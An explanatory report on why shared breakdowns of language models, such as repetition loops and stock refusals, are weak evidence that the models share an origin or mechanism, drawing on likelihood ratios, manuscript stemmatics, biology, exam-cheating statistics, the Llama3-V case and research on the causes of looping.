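# Shared breakdowns of AI models as misleading evidence of common origin or mechanism

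## What is a degenerate failure, and what do people infer from one?

Large language models break down in recognisable ways. A model may repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit, produce grammatical nonsense, return an empty answer or refuse a harmless request with a stock apology. When two models break down in the same way, observers often conclude that the models are related. They may suspect that one developer copied the other's model, or that the two models work alike inside.

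Inferring that two models are related because they fail in the same way is sometimes correct. The strength of the evidence depends on how often unrelated models also fail that way. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio (the probability of the shared failure if the models are related, divided by its probability if they are not). Many breakdowns are weak evidence by this measure. *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (2026) asked language models from several companies to sort the copies of a text into families. Some attempts ended in empty or unreadable answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus refused one of the texts. Google's Gemini and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax both used up their output limit while still reasoning. A long problem and a cap on length are enough to explain both failures, so the similarity gives little reason to think that Google and MiniMax share a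 model.

Companies now have a financial stake in claims that one model derives from another. Wright (2026), in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*, reported that JoyIn, a Chinese robotics start-up, had accused OpenAI of training on the outputs of JoyIn's systems for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Some weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relayed allegations that two Chinese developers had in turn trained newer models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs.

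### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word, which a program called the tokenizer produces. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the example model in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A rule then picks one token, which is added to the tokens so far, and the model computes new probabilities. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit.

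The rule for picking the next token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Random decoding, or sampling, draws a token by chance according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. A common compromise is top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share p of the total probability. At p = 0 this is greedy decoding, and at p = 1 it is sampling from all tokens. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) points out that greedy decoding follows a single path. Once repetition has become the most probable continuation, greedy decoding therefore cannot try another.

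The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its network affect one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights as the model learns to predict that text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A developer may also quantise a finished model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory.

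A model passes its input through many layers of computation to produce an output. Each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called hidden representations. Users never see these, but a researcher with access to the weights can record them and compare them with another model's.

### Degenerate failures and specific errors

A degenerate failure is a breakdown that looks much the same whatever the question. Examples include looping text, incoherence, empty answers, answers that stop midway, and refusal templates, which are the stock sentences models use to decline requests.

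Suppose a user asks two models to summarise a forty-page lease, and each writes two good paragraphs and then repeats "Let me know if you have any questions." about three hundred times. Both models also end a history of the bicycle this way, so the repetition isn't specific to leases and the match is less striking than it first looks. The models may have a common ancestor, or each may have become incoherent during a long output and defaulted to a closing phrase that chat models use all the time.

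Such a failure can have any of several causes. In *DharmaOCR*, a paper on models that transcribe scanned documents, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) attribute repetitive and generic output to an interaction between the training objective, the model's internal workings and the decoding method, rather than to a single root cause. In this report, "general degradation" means a loss of normal function that many different causes can produce and that looks much the same whatever the cause.

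A specific error is a particular wrong answer that depends on the question and that few unrelated models would give. Suppose a user asks two models who designed a small railway bridge that opened in 1874. Both name Harmon Pell, an engineer who never existed, and both date the bridge to 1869. Neither mentions Pell when asked about a different bridge. There are many possible wrong answers about this bridge, so two unrelated models would be unlikely to give the same one by chance. The match still doesn't show how the models came to share the mistake, since both might have been trained on the same faulty web page.

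A wrong answer counts as a specific error only if it is rare as well as dependent on the question. A weak model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is answering the question, but many other weak models might make the same mistake. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), whose method *Stemma* tests whether one model descends from another, list three reasons why unrelated models may agree on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question: the question is ambiguous, the official answer is mistaken, or one of the wrong options is attractive.

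Scholars who reconstruct the family trees of manuscripts have long applied the same restriction, grouping copies into a family only when they share features found in no other copy. The language models in *Testing stemmata against the evidence* cited 306 features as evidence for the families they proposed. Of these, 192 did occur in every copy named, but only 125 of the 192 were absent from all other copies. About a third of the true resemblances were therefore useless as evidence of a family.

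The two kinds of failure can also appear in one output. Suppose both models in the lease example had ended by repeating the same misprinted telephone number. The looping would still be degenerate, but the number would need a separate explanation.

### A working rule for looping text

A repetition loop, in which the same string appears again and again, is the easiest degenerate failure to detect by program. One exact rule, which Kwon and Zou (2026) used in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, has three conditions:

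- the output contains a string of at least 10 characters;
- that string occurs at least five times in a row;
- the repeated stretch fills at least 5% of the output.

The smallest loop that can count is thus 50 characters long. In outputs of more than 1,000 characters, the third condition requires a longer loop, so an output of 20,000 characters needs a loop of at least 1,000. A six-character phrase falls below the 10-character minimum, but two copies side by side make a string of twelve, so the loop counts once the phrase has occurred ten times. This is why some of the most common repeated phrases in Kwon and Zou's data are a shorter phrase written twice.

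Other researchers define repetition differently. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) requires the same sequence of ten tokens to appear three times, at equal intervals, within 100 tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) requires a sequence of 30 tokens to appear at least 20 times, or 10 times for models that write shorter answers. Suppose a model writes a twelve-token sentence, about 50 characters long, eight times in a row and then recovers. The ten-token rule counts this as repetition, but the 30-token rule does not, because no sequence of that length occurs more than six times. The working rule counts these 400 or so repeated characters only if the whole output is 8,000 characters or fewer. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of looping for the same model.

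Any rule of this kind will miss many failures. A model passes as healthy if it produces page after page of disconnected phrases without repeating one, or if it returns nothing at all. A counter is enough to hide a loop, because "Step 41: check again" and "Step 42: check again" are different strings. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes loops of meaning in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In these loops, a model keeps returning to the same argument, and methods that work well on simple verbatim repetition miss them. The rule can also flag healthy output, since a divider of fifty hyphens in a short answer meets all three conditions.

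### What "related" can mean

Suppose the evidence is good and two models really are related. That could still mean several different things.

Models that fail in the same way may descend from the same trained weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, count two models as related if both inherit from a common ancestor through operations such as fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. Models that started from separate random weights count as unrelated, even if their architecture, data and outputs all match. Brand names don't reliably show whether models are related. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) treats Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, as separate roots because neither was made by further training the other.

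A model may instead have learned from another model's outputs. A student distilled into fresh weights inherits none of its teacher's weights, and Thakur and Khoury class the two as unrelated even if the student imitates the teacher perfectly, though a court or a rival company might well disagree. A model can also descend from one parent through its weights and another through the outputs it was trained on. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by taking weights from Alibaba's Qwen series and training them on the outputs of its own larger model, R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined this model, a smaller sibling and twelve models that other developers had trained from the two, and found that traces of the distillation persisted in all twelve.

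From here on, "common origin" means either descent from the same trained weights or training on another model's outputs. The two require different evidence, so anyone claiming a common origin has to specify which one they mean.

Three weaker relations are often mistaken for common origin. Two developers may train on the same data, such as The Pile, a public collection of text. Their models can still differ in training schedule, data order, tokenizer and much else, as Vera Zúñiga (2026) notes in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Two models may share a tokenizer, since a developer can adopt a published one and train everything else from scratch. Or they may share an architecture, the network's design before any training. Thakur and Khoury compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of compatible design. Three were documented descendants, and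 the other seven had the same architecture but were trained independently. Any of these relations might help explain a shared failure, and none involves copying a trained model.

### Common mechanism is a separate claim

Two models have a common mechanism if the same internal process produces the behaviour in both, whatever their history. Matching outputs do not establish a common mechanism.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, showed that a single model can produce the same loop in partly different ways. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the openings of ordinary human sentences and kept those after which greedy decoding fell into a loop. For each loop, they built a second prompt that presented the looping sequence twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated text, token for token. After the ordinary openings, the model assigned the loop a high probability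 from the start, whereas after the constructed prompts the probability started low and rose. The researchers also measured how much each attention head, a component through which the network draws on earlier tokens, contributed to continuing the loop. Two heads were active in both conditions, a third contributed strongly only after the ordinary openings, and a fourth only after the constructed prompts. The same loop in two different models is therefore weak evidence that they produced it in the same way.

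Models can also resemble each other internally without sharing an origin. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports an arrangement of hidden representations that recurs across small language models. Its preregistered hypothesis was that the arrangement reflects shared lineage. The hypothesis failed. Two models added for the test, both trained from scratch without a teacher, ranked fifth and seventh out of fourteen on this property, above both of the Llama models that Meta had made with the help of distillation.

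### Four uses of similarity

Researchers put similarity between models to four main uses, and a shared breakdown can mislead them in each.

One inference is about ancestry. Zhang and colleagues test whether a suspect model is identical to a source model or derived from it, and they count the two as unrelated if they are merely similar in architecture, training or performance. A second inference is about representations, or whether two networks organise information alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, separates those that compare intermediate layers from those that compare outputs, and warns that each gives only a partial view.

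People also use similar failures to compare models' capabilities. If two models get the same questions wrong in the same way, they may have the same limits, which would make one a poor check on the other. Models that share errors are not necessarily related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied 30 models and found that a distance measure designed to infer lineage added nothing to its own diversity measure in predicting which models would share wrong answers.

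The fourth use is grouping, in which researchers map many models and look for clusters. *TokenPrint* (2026) builds such a map from 250 runs of each model and can place models that share no weights. Its clusters are meant as hypotheses about lineage that more targeted tests can confirm or reject.

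## When is a shared error evidence of common origin?

A shared error is evidence of common origin if its likelihood ratio is above 1, and strong evidence only if the ratio is far above 1. Loops and specific errors can have enormously different ratios. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an observer picks two models from a large public collection in which about one pair in a hundred is related. The prior odds that the two are related, before anyone looks at their outputs, are 1 to 99. The observer sees the first model fall into a repetition loop and checks whether the second does too. Suppose the second model loops with probability 0.30 if the two are related and 0.25 if they are not. If it does loop, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.25, or 1.2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.2 to 99, so the probability that the models are related is still only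 about 1%.

Now suppose the first model gives a rare wrong answer instead. The second model repeats it with probability 0.60 if the two are related and 0.01 if they are not. The ratio is 60, so the odds become 60 to 99, and the probability that the models are related rises to about 38%. Another shared error of this kind, independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 60 again. They are now 3,600 to 99, a probability of about 97%.

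Counting pairs gives the same results. The table starts with 10,000 pairs in which the first model has failed, 100 of them related and 9,900 unrelated.

| What the second model shares | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loop | 30 | 2,475 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| One specific error | 60 | 99 | 60 | 38% |
| Two independent specific errors | 36 | about 1 | 3,600 | 97% |

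Most of the difference comes from the unrelated pairs. Related models share the specific error only twice as often as they share the loop, but unrelated models share it 25 times less often. The result is therefore very sensitive to how often unrelated models share the error. If five unrelated models in a hundred gave the same wrong answer, rather than one, the ratio would fall to 12 and the probability that the pair is related to about 11%. Anyone who relies on a specific error needs to know how often models known to be unrelated to the pair make it too.

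The prior odds matter as well. An observer who already has good reason to suspect kinship might start at even odds. One shared specific error would raise the probability from 50% to 98%, while a shared loop would raise it only to 55%.

### A hundred loops with one cause

Suppose the observer runs both models on a hundred long prompts, and both loop on every one. Multiplying the ratio of 1.2 by itself a hundred times would overstate the evidence. It would give a ratio of about 83 million, and odds of more than 800,000 to 1 that the models are related.

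The multiplication is valid only if the loops are independent, meaning that one shared loop doesn't make the next more likely once we know whether the models are related. Here the loops may well have a single cause. Perhaps the observer used greedy decoding with a very high length limit, and any model that loops on one long prompt under these settings loops on all of them. In that case, after the first shared loop, the other ninety-nine are practically certain whether or not the models are related, so each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is still 1.2, and the probability of kinship is still about 1%.

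Specific errors can depend on each other in the same way. In the railway bridge example, a model that learned the wrong name for the engineer from a faulty web page probably learned the wrong date there too. Suppose two models that share the wrong name also share the wrong date with probability 0.8 if they are related and 0.5 if they are not. The date then contributes a ratio of 1.6 instead of 60. Together the two errors give a ratio of 96 and a probability of about 49%, compared with 97% if the errors were independent.

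### Errors that two scribes would not both make

Editors of ancient texts usually have no original, only later copies that disagree. They work out which copies descend from which using Lachmann's method, named after the German classicist Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), although many scholars helped to develop it. The method produces a family tree called a stemma, a word that Zhang and colleagues borrowed for their lineage test.

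Editors use shared errors, not shared correct text, to infer descent, because any careful scribe would preserve the correct text. According to Maas's *Textkritik* (1927), if two copies share errors that no other copy has, and each also has at least one error of its own, both go back to a common source that the other copies do not descend from. The other copies serve the same purpose here as background models. Maas added that where two scribes could have made the same error independently, the reading of their common source remains in doubt. He later called errors that are evidence of common descent "conjunctive". His definition, quoted in the University of Antwerp's *error (conjunctive)*, requires it to be "highly improbable" that the two scribes made the error independently.

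A shared error is better evidence of common origin when copyists are unlikely to have made it independently. In Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Chiesa compares the three main manuscripts of a satire by the Roman writer Seneca. Two of them have "actibus", which makes no sense in the passage, instead of Seneca's "ac talibus" ("and such"). Chiesa takes this as proof that the two copies are related. Both copies also replace "mimum" ("mime") with the much more common word "nimium" ("a lot"). Two scribes might easily have made that substitution independently, so it would prove nothing by itself.

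It isn't always obvious which kind an error is. All three manuscripts have "fama" or "famam" ("fame") where Seneca wrote "Fabam", part of the name of a cheap theatre piece. Chiesa attributes the mistake to an ancestor of all three. But he also supposes that medieval scribes did not understand the expression, and a scribe who doesn't know a word is quite likely to replace it with a familiar one. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* notes that some scholars consider an error's evidential value a matter of degree and have tried to weight errors accordingly. A likelihood ratio is one such weight.

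Editors also know not to count dependent evidence twice. If three copies descend from one lost manuscript and a fourth descends separately from the original, the three count as one witness, with no more authority than the fourth. Likewise, a hundred loops with one cause count as one observation.

One reason the comparison with language models fails is what editors call contamination, which happens when a scribe combines several older copies. Maas thought that this made it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to rule out copies as worthless. Such mixing is ordinary among language models, as with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model. A model can also pick up another's phrases from web pages that quote them, which is one proposed explanation for a refusal in which xAI's Grok cited OpenAI's policy. Maas observed that obvious damage, especially a gap in the text, hardly ever spreads through contamination,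 so it can still reveal the main line of descent. This helps less with models, because a developer who trains on another model's outputs without checking them will copy obvious mistakes too.

The comparison also fails when the errors differ. Maas held that an error can prove two copies independent if no scribe of the period could have corrected it by guesswork (University of Antwerp, *error (separative)*). Few errors in a language model meet that condition, since a developer can supply the right answer in further training. A model that lacks its supposed parent's mistakes may therefore still be its descendant.

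### Similar bodies without common descent

Biologists face the same difficulty, because unrelated animals can evolve the same features in similar conditions. Charles Darwin wrote that such adaptive resemblances were "almost valueless" for working out descent. The National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010) contrasts the torpedo shape shared by sharks and dolphins with the tailbones shared by humans and monkeys. The tailbones are much better evidence of common ancestry because they are useless to humans, whereas natural selection might be expected to produce a torpedo shape in any large aquatic predator.

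A shared feature is weak evidence of common ancestry if it would probably appear anyway. A repetition loop might well appear anyway, so as evidence it resembles the torpedo shape, even though the loop is useless.

Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put Darwin's idea into mathematical form. Let p be the probability that any one species has a certain trait. If two species share the trait, and their supposed common ancestor lived very recently, the likelihood ratio is about 1/p. For ancestors further back, their simplest model gives:

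likelihood ratio = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt)

Here t is the time since the common ancestor and r is the rate at which the trait changes. The last term starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the two lines diverge, so the ratio shrinks towards 1.

With the invented numbers above, the ratio cannot exceed 4 for a loop that a quarter of unrelated models show, however closely related the two models are. It can reach 100 for an error that one unrelated model in a hundred makes. When the last term of the formula has fallen to one half, the ratios are 2.5 and 50.5.

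The strength of the evidence depends on a trait's rate of change, r, as well as its rarity. Sober and Steel use this point to argue that Darwin overgeneralised. Some useful traits hardly change once a lineage has them, because selection removes the variants. Sharing such a trait can be stronger evidence of common ancestry than sharing an equally common trait that drifts freely. The genetic code is probably an example. It does the same job in all living things, yet biologists still regard its near universality as strong evidence of common ancestry. If a trait has a hundred equally probable forms, halving its rate of change can multiply the likelihood ratio by as much as 5.5. By the same reasoning, a rare error that usually survives fine-tuning is better evidence of descent than an equally rare one that fine-tuning usually erases.

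Sober and Steel's result depends on several assumptions, and language models can violate at least two of them. One is that the two species' ancestors, if separate, acquired their traits independently. Two models trained from scratch on much the same web pages did not acquire their errors independently, so p has to come from background models trained on similar data, or it will be too low.

Another assumption is that a trait in the common ancestor changes the probability of the trait in the same direction for both descendants. Suppose a developer copies a model and trains away its best-known mistakes. Those mistakes are then less likely to appear in the copy than in an unrelated model, so finding one in both the original and a suspected copy could count against copying. Sober and Steel construct a similar biological case, where the shared trait has a probability of about 0.02 under common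 ancestry and about 0.26 under separate ancestry.

Helgeson (2016) argues in *Modus Darwin reconsidered* that inferring ancestry from similarity has serious limitations, and that Darwin did not reason this way.

### Copied exam answers

Universities that look for cheating on multiple-choice exams have a problem very close to that of comparing models. Two students who never met will still give many of the same answers, including some of the same wrong ones. Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, calculates how many matches to expect from honest students. For students A and B, the probability of a match on one question is:

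pA × pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB) × (sum of w²)

The first part is the probability that both students are right. The second is the probability that both are wrong and choose the same option. Each w is the share of wrong answers that go to one option. If three wrong options are equally popular, two students who are both wrong agree a third of the time. If one option attracts 90% of the wrong answers and the others 5% each, they agree more than 80% of the time.

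Wesolowsky estimates pA from the student's overall score and the proportion of the class that answered the question correctly. Ignoring question difficulty makes the expected overlap too small. Suppose two unrelated models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors fell at random, they would both be wrong on about 40 questions. If instead all the errors fell among the 400 hardest questions, where each model is wrong half the time, the expected overlap would be 100. An observer who expected 40 would wrongly treat the extra 60 shared errors as evidence of common origin.

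These details were central to the argument in an American court case. Two of the 64 candidates in a professional exam had each answered 93 of 100 questions correctly, and five of their seven wrong answers were identical. An expert for the prosecution put the probability of such a match at 14 in 100,000. DiSario, Olinsky and colleagues (2009), who analysed the answers for the defence, report in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Determine the Likelihood of Cheating* that 73% of all pairs of candidates shared at least five identical wrong answers. On one question, 62 of the 64 candidates had chosen the same wrong option.

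The 73% is less reassuring than it sounds, because weaker candidates make more errors and so have more chances to match. The five answers themselves are more informative. They were chosen by 14%, 45%, 97%, 38% and 73% of candidates. If the answers were independent, a typical candidate would give all five with a probability of about 1.7%, so we would expect about one of the other 63 candidates to do so by chance. A candidate who scored 93 would be less likely to. When DiSario and colleagues also required the matching candidate to score at least 93, none of their 100,000 simulated exams produced a match. They objected that such a narrow condition would make other, unsuspected pairs look guilty. The defendant lost, but a higher court set the decision aside on procedural grounds.

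The number of comparisons also matters. A class of 400 students contains 79,800 pairs. Wesolowsky warns that some of these pairs will almost certainly lie more than three standard deviations above the expected number of matches, even if nobody cheats. If the matches were normally distributed, about 108 pairs would. A pair found by searching the whole class must therefore meet a much higher standard than a pair an invigilator already suspected. Wesolowsky corrects for this by multiplying each pair's probability by the number of pairs searched. In one class of 348, two students gave the same answer to 47 of 50 questions, when the expected number was 26. The probability of so many matches by chance was about 7 in a trillion for that pair, and still only about 4 in 10 million after the correction. The same correction is needed when someone searches hundreds of AI models for the two that fail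 most alike, since even 200 models make 19,900 pairs.

The exam comparison is weakest on what the candidates learned beforehand. Accused students most often reply that they studied together. Wesolowsky rejects this because many students study together without sitting together, yet nearly all the pairs that the program flagged, in some 40 classes, had sat next to each other. Models have no equivalent of seating to check, and many were trained on the same web pages, so an investigator needs some other way to rule out shared training data as the cause.

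### The Llama3-V case

In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode, the two had very similar code, with some variables renamed. They also had the same tokenizer, including special symbols that the MiniCPM developers had defined themselves.

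ModelBest then tried Llama3-V on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Like MiniCPM, Llama3-V could identify the ancient characters, and it made the same mistakes. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, as saying that his team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data.

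The mistakes were much better evidence than most shared errors because the models made them on unpublished material. Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, so a mistake that came from Llama 3 would have shown only that they shared a base model, which was already known. A mistake that came from public web pages could have meant only that both had trained on the same pages. Neither explanation works well for errors on unpublished material. Some of the mistakes may have been easy ones, since two similar characters could confuse any model, but that wouldn't explain how Llama3-V had learned to read the slips. If both models had just produced looping text when shown the slips, the test would have revealed almost nothing about a common origin.

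The shared code and tokenizer help show what kind of copying took place. Llama3-V could have acquired the mistakes just by training on MiniCPM's outputs. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the two models also had the same structure and configuration file. Together, these matches make it more likely that someone took the finished model and altered it slightly. Without the mistakes, the other matches would have been weaker evidence, since independently trained models can also share code and a tokenizer.

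The accusers themselves reported the identical mistakes, and Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) describes how state media used the affair to disparage American research. The accusation soon had support beyond the accusers' word. On 3 June, two members of the Llama3-V team publicly apologised for failing to check that the work was original, said that a third member had written the code, and withdrew the model.

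## Why do unrelated models fall into the same loops?

The last section's worked example assumed that one unrelated model in four would loop, but real rates vary widely with the task and settings. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measured loop rates in two small open models under default settings. On prose prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of outputs and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. On prompts for structured output, Qwen looped in 21% and Llama in 16%. Greedy decoding can raise the rate much further. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 human sentences, and it fell into a loop after 82% of them.

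Large models loop too. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred models, ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. Their developers put all six through a separate training stage to counter loops.

Researchers have traced looping to several causes, none of which requires two models to be related.

### Each repeat makes the next more likely

A language model given the words "I love" assigns some probability to "oranges" as the next word. It usually assigns a higher probability when given "I love oranges. I love", because the context now contains an example to copy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* by repeating each of 3,000 sentences 100 times and feeding the results to a model with 750 million parameters. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised it again until it levelled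 off. The effect also appeared in the 1,000 sentences made of random tokens, so the repeated text doesn't have to make sense.

Small increases in these probabilities matter because a loop continues only if the model repeats every token. In an invented example, suppose a model samples its tokens at random and has just repeated a twelve-token sentence. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence repeats again with probability 0.9¹², or 28%, and the loop soon ends. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 89%, and we should expect about 8 more copies. At 0.999, it is almost 99%, and we should expect about 83. Greedy decoding can sustain a loop at lower probabilities, since each repeated token only has to be the most probable one.

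Xu and colleagues also found that repetition reinforced a sentence more strongly if the sentence was probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces probable sentences. This may be one reason so many loops consist of bland, common phrases, which unrelated models are likely to share.

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why models copy in the first place. People hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles on which Xu and colleagues trained their model, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

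### Repetition in the training data

People do repeat words and short phrases all the time. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models learn to loop from this ordinary repetition. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different two-word sequences)/(total number of two-word sequences)

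They sorted the texts in each of five collections by this score, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The output was also more repetitive than the training data, with rep-2 scores more than ten times as high.

Sorting texts by repetitiveness doesn't show that repetition itself causes loops, because repetitive texts may differ from other texts in many ways. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on complete collections. Whenever a phrase occurred more than once in a training passage, they hid its occurrences from the model's attention mechanism with probability 0.6. The model still had to predict the passage, but it could rely much less on copying. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of randomly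 chosen words hidden.

| Training on Wikitext-103 | rep-2 of greedy output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47% |
| Random words hidden | 38% |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 10% |
| Human text, for comparison | 4% |

Two other collections, one of legal texts and one of web pages, gave the same ordering. This is the best causal evidence on the question, since the researchers changed one thing about training and measured the result. However, the models were small by current standards, and the treatment made the model that couldn't see repeats noticeably worse at predicting real text.

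Models learn to copy partly because copying helps them predict human text. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in human text. About half were grammatical, a quarter reflected the subject of the text, and a quarter arose because English has few ways of saying a thing, as with "pair of". When the researchers hid the earlier occurrences from an ordinary model, its predictions of the subject-related words became clearly worse, while its predictions of the other two kinds hardly changed. For example, a model that has just read an engineer's unusual name predicts better if it expects the name again. This kind of copying improves predictions of human text no matter who collects the text, so two unconnected developers will both end up with models that copy.

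A second training experiment, in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023), supports the same conclusion. Models trained on ordinary text fell into loops under greedy decoding. A model trained on non-repetitive text sometimes reused an earlier sentence but didn't fall into a loop.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on different sets of instructions. Fine-tuning on a set with little repetition reduced the rep-2 score of the model's output from 48% to 15%, while fine-tuning on a more repetitive set raised it to 54%. The two fine-tuned models started from the same weights, yet one repeated itself more than three times as much as the other.

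### Words that many others lead into

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attribute the loops to language itself. In most languages, a few words follow a great many others, so a text that reaches one of these words can easily return to it. One of their examples is "but I like it but I like it but I like".

A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word. Because the probabilities after any one word add up to 1, the average inflow across a vocabulary is about 1. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a word that follows every other word with probability 0.05 would have an inflow of about 2,500.

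To turn this into a theory, Fu and colleagues assumed a model that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. They measured its tendency to loop as:

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ)/(ζn)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

B is the table of probabilities for moving from each word to each other word. The trace, tr, adds up every word's chance of recurring after 2k steps, which is enough for two trips round a loop of k words. ζn is the average number of words that can come next. When many words can come next, the terms shrink quickly and R is small. Under greedy decoding only one word can come next, so ζn is 1, the terms don't shrink, and R can grow without limit.

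In the greedy case, if each word always has the same successor, then once any word recurs, everything that followed it recurs too. Such a model has to loop unless it reaches an end marker first.

Real language models use far more than one word of context, so the theory can only approximate them. Fu and colleagues proved that R changes little if the wider context changes the one-word probabilities only slightly. Xu and colleagues doubt that this describes real loops, because the probability of another copy rises with the number of earlier copies. If a model used only the last word, its predictions could not depend on that number.

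Li and colleagues tested the inflow theory using a method Fu and colleagues had proposed, which merges high-inflow pairs of words into single units so that the second word no longer receives all that inflow. On Wikitext-103, this lowered rep-2 from 47% to 42%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive, about a quarter as much text, lowered it to 44%. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52%. The method apparently works because it removes repetition from the training data, and inflow by itself matters much less.

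### Copying circuits

Other researchers look for the cause inside the trained network. The leading candidates are induction heads, which are attention heads that complete a pattern from earlier in the text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat" and later "The cat". At the second "cat", the head finds the first one, attends to the token after it and makes "sat" more likely. These heads emerge during training even in very small models.

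Loops depend on this kind of copying. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises one account in which loops begin when induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads, and the next-token probabilities then collapse onto the copied text. Developers can't simply remove induction heads because, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), they are crucial when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

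This explanation is compatible with the one based on training data, because the data affects how induction heads develop. Vera Zúñiga cites research in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the data determined whether these heads formed at all.

Induction heads are so common that finding them in two looping models would be weak evidence of common ancestry. They also don't seem to be the whole mechanism behind the loops. *Repetition Neurons* located neurons connected with repetition and compared their positions with those of induction heads in three models. In Google's Gemma-2B, the neurons and heads partly lined up, with two peaks in the same layers. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, they didn't line up strongly. The three models may therefore sustain their loops in somewhat different ways.

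### One loop, two mechanisms

Mahaut and Franzon's work shows that very different mechanisms can produce the same loop, even within one model. They compared cases where the model produced the same text from an ordinary opening and from a prompt that already repeated it. Both cases involved the same two attention heads, but the timing differed. After ordinary openings, these heads peaked abruptly at the second copy. The researchers suggest that the loop starts in some other way, and that the repeated text triggers the copying mechanism once there are two copies.

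In the rest of the network, many heads each contributed a little to continuing natural loops, and none pushed strongly against them. In prompted loops, most heads contributed almost nothing either way, while a few pushed towards breaking the loop, more strongly with each copy of the repeated text.

The two kinds of loop also responded differently to random sampling. In one case the repeated text was an advertisement for a free download of "Mortal Kombat: Legacy". Both prompts produced it with greedy decoding, so the greedy outputs alone gave no sign of the difference. When the researchers raised p, which lets less probable tokens through, the prompted loop stayed the same at 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The natural loop turned into an advertisement for a different film at 0.2 and was replaced by other text at 0.6. Across the whole dataset, prompted loops kept their wording once the prompt contained several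 copies, whereas natural loops varied much more.

The result comes from a single family of models, Pythia, and may depend on model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of loop relied on the same two attention heads. Mahaut and Franzon had to run the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, at reduced numerical precision to save computing power, and they treat its attention results with caution.

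### From repetition to invention

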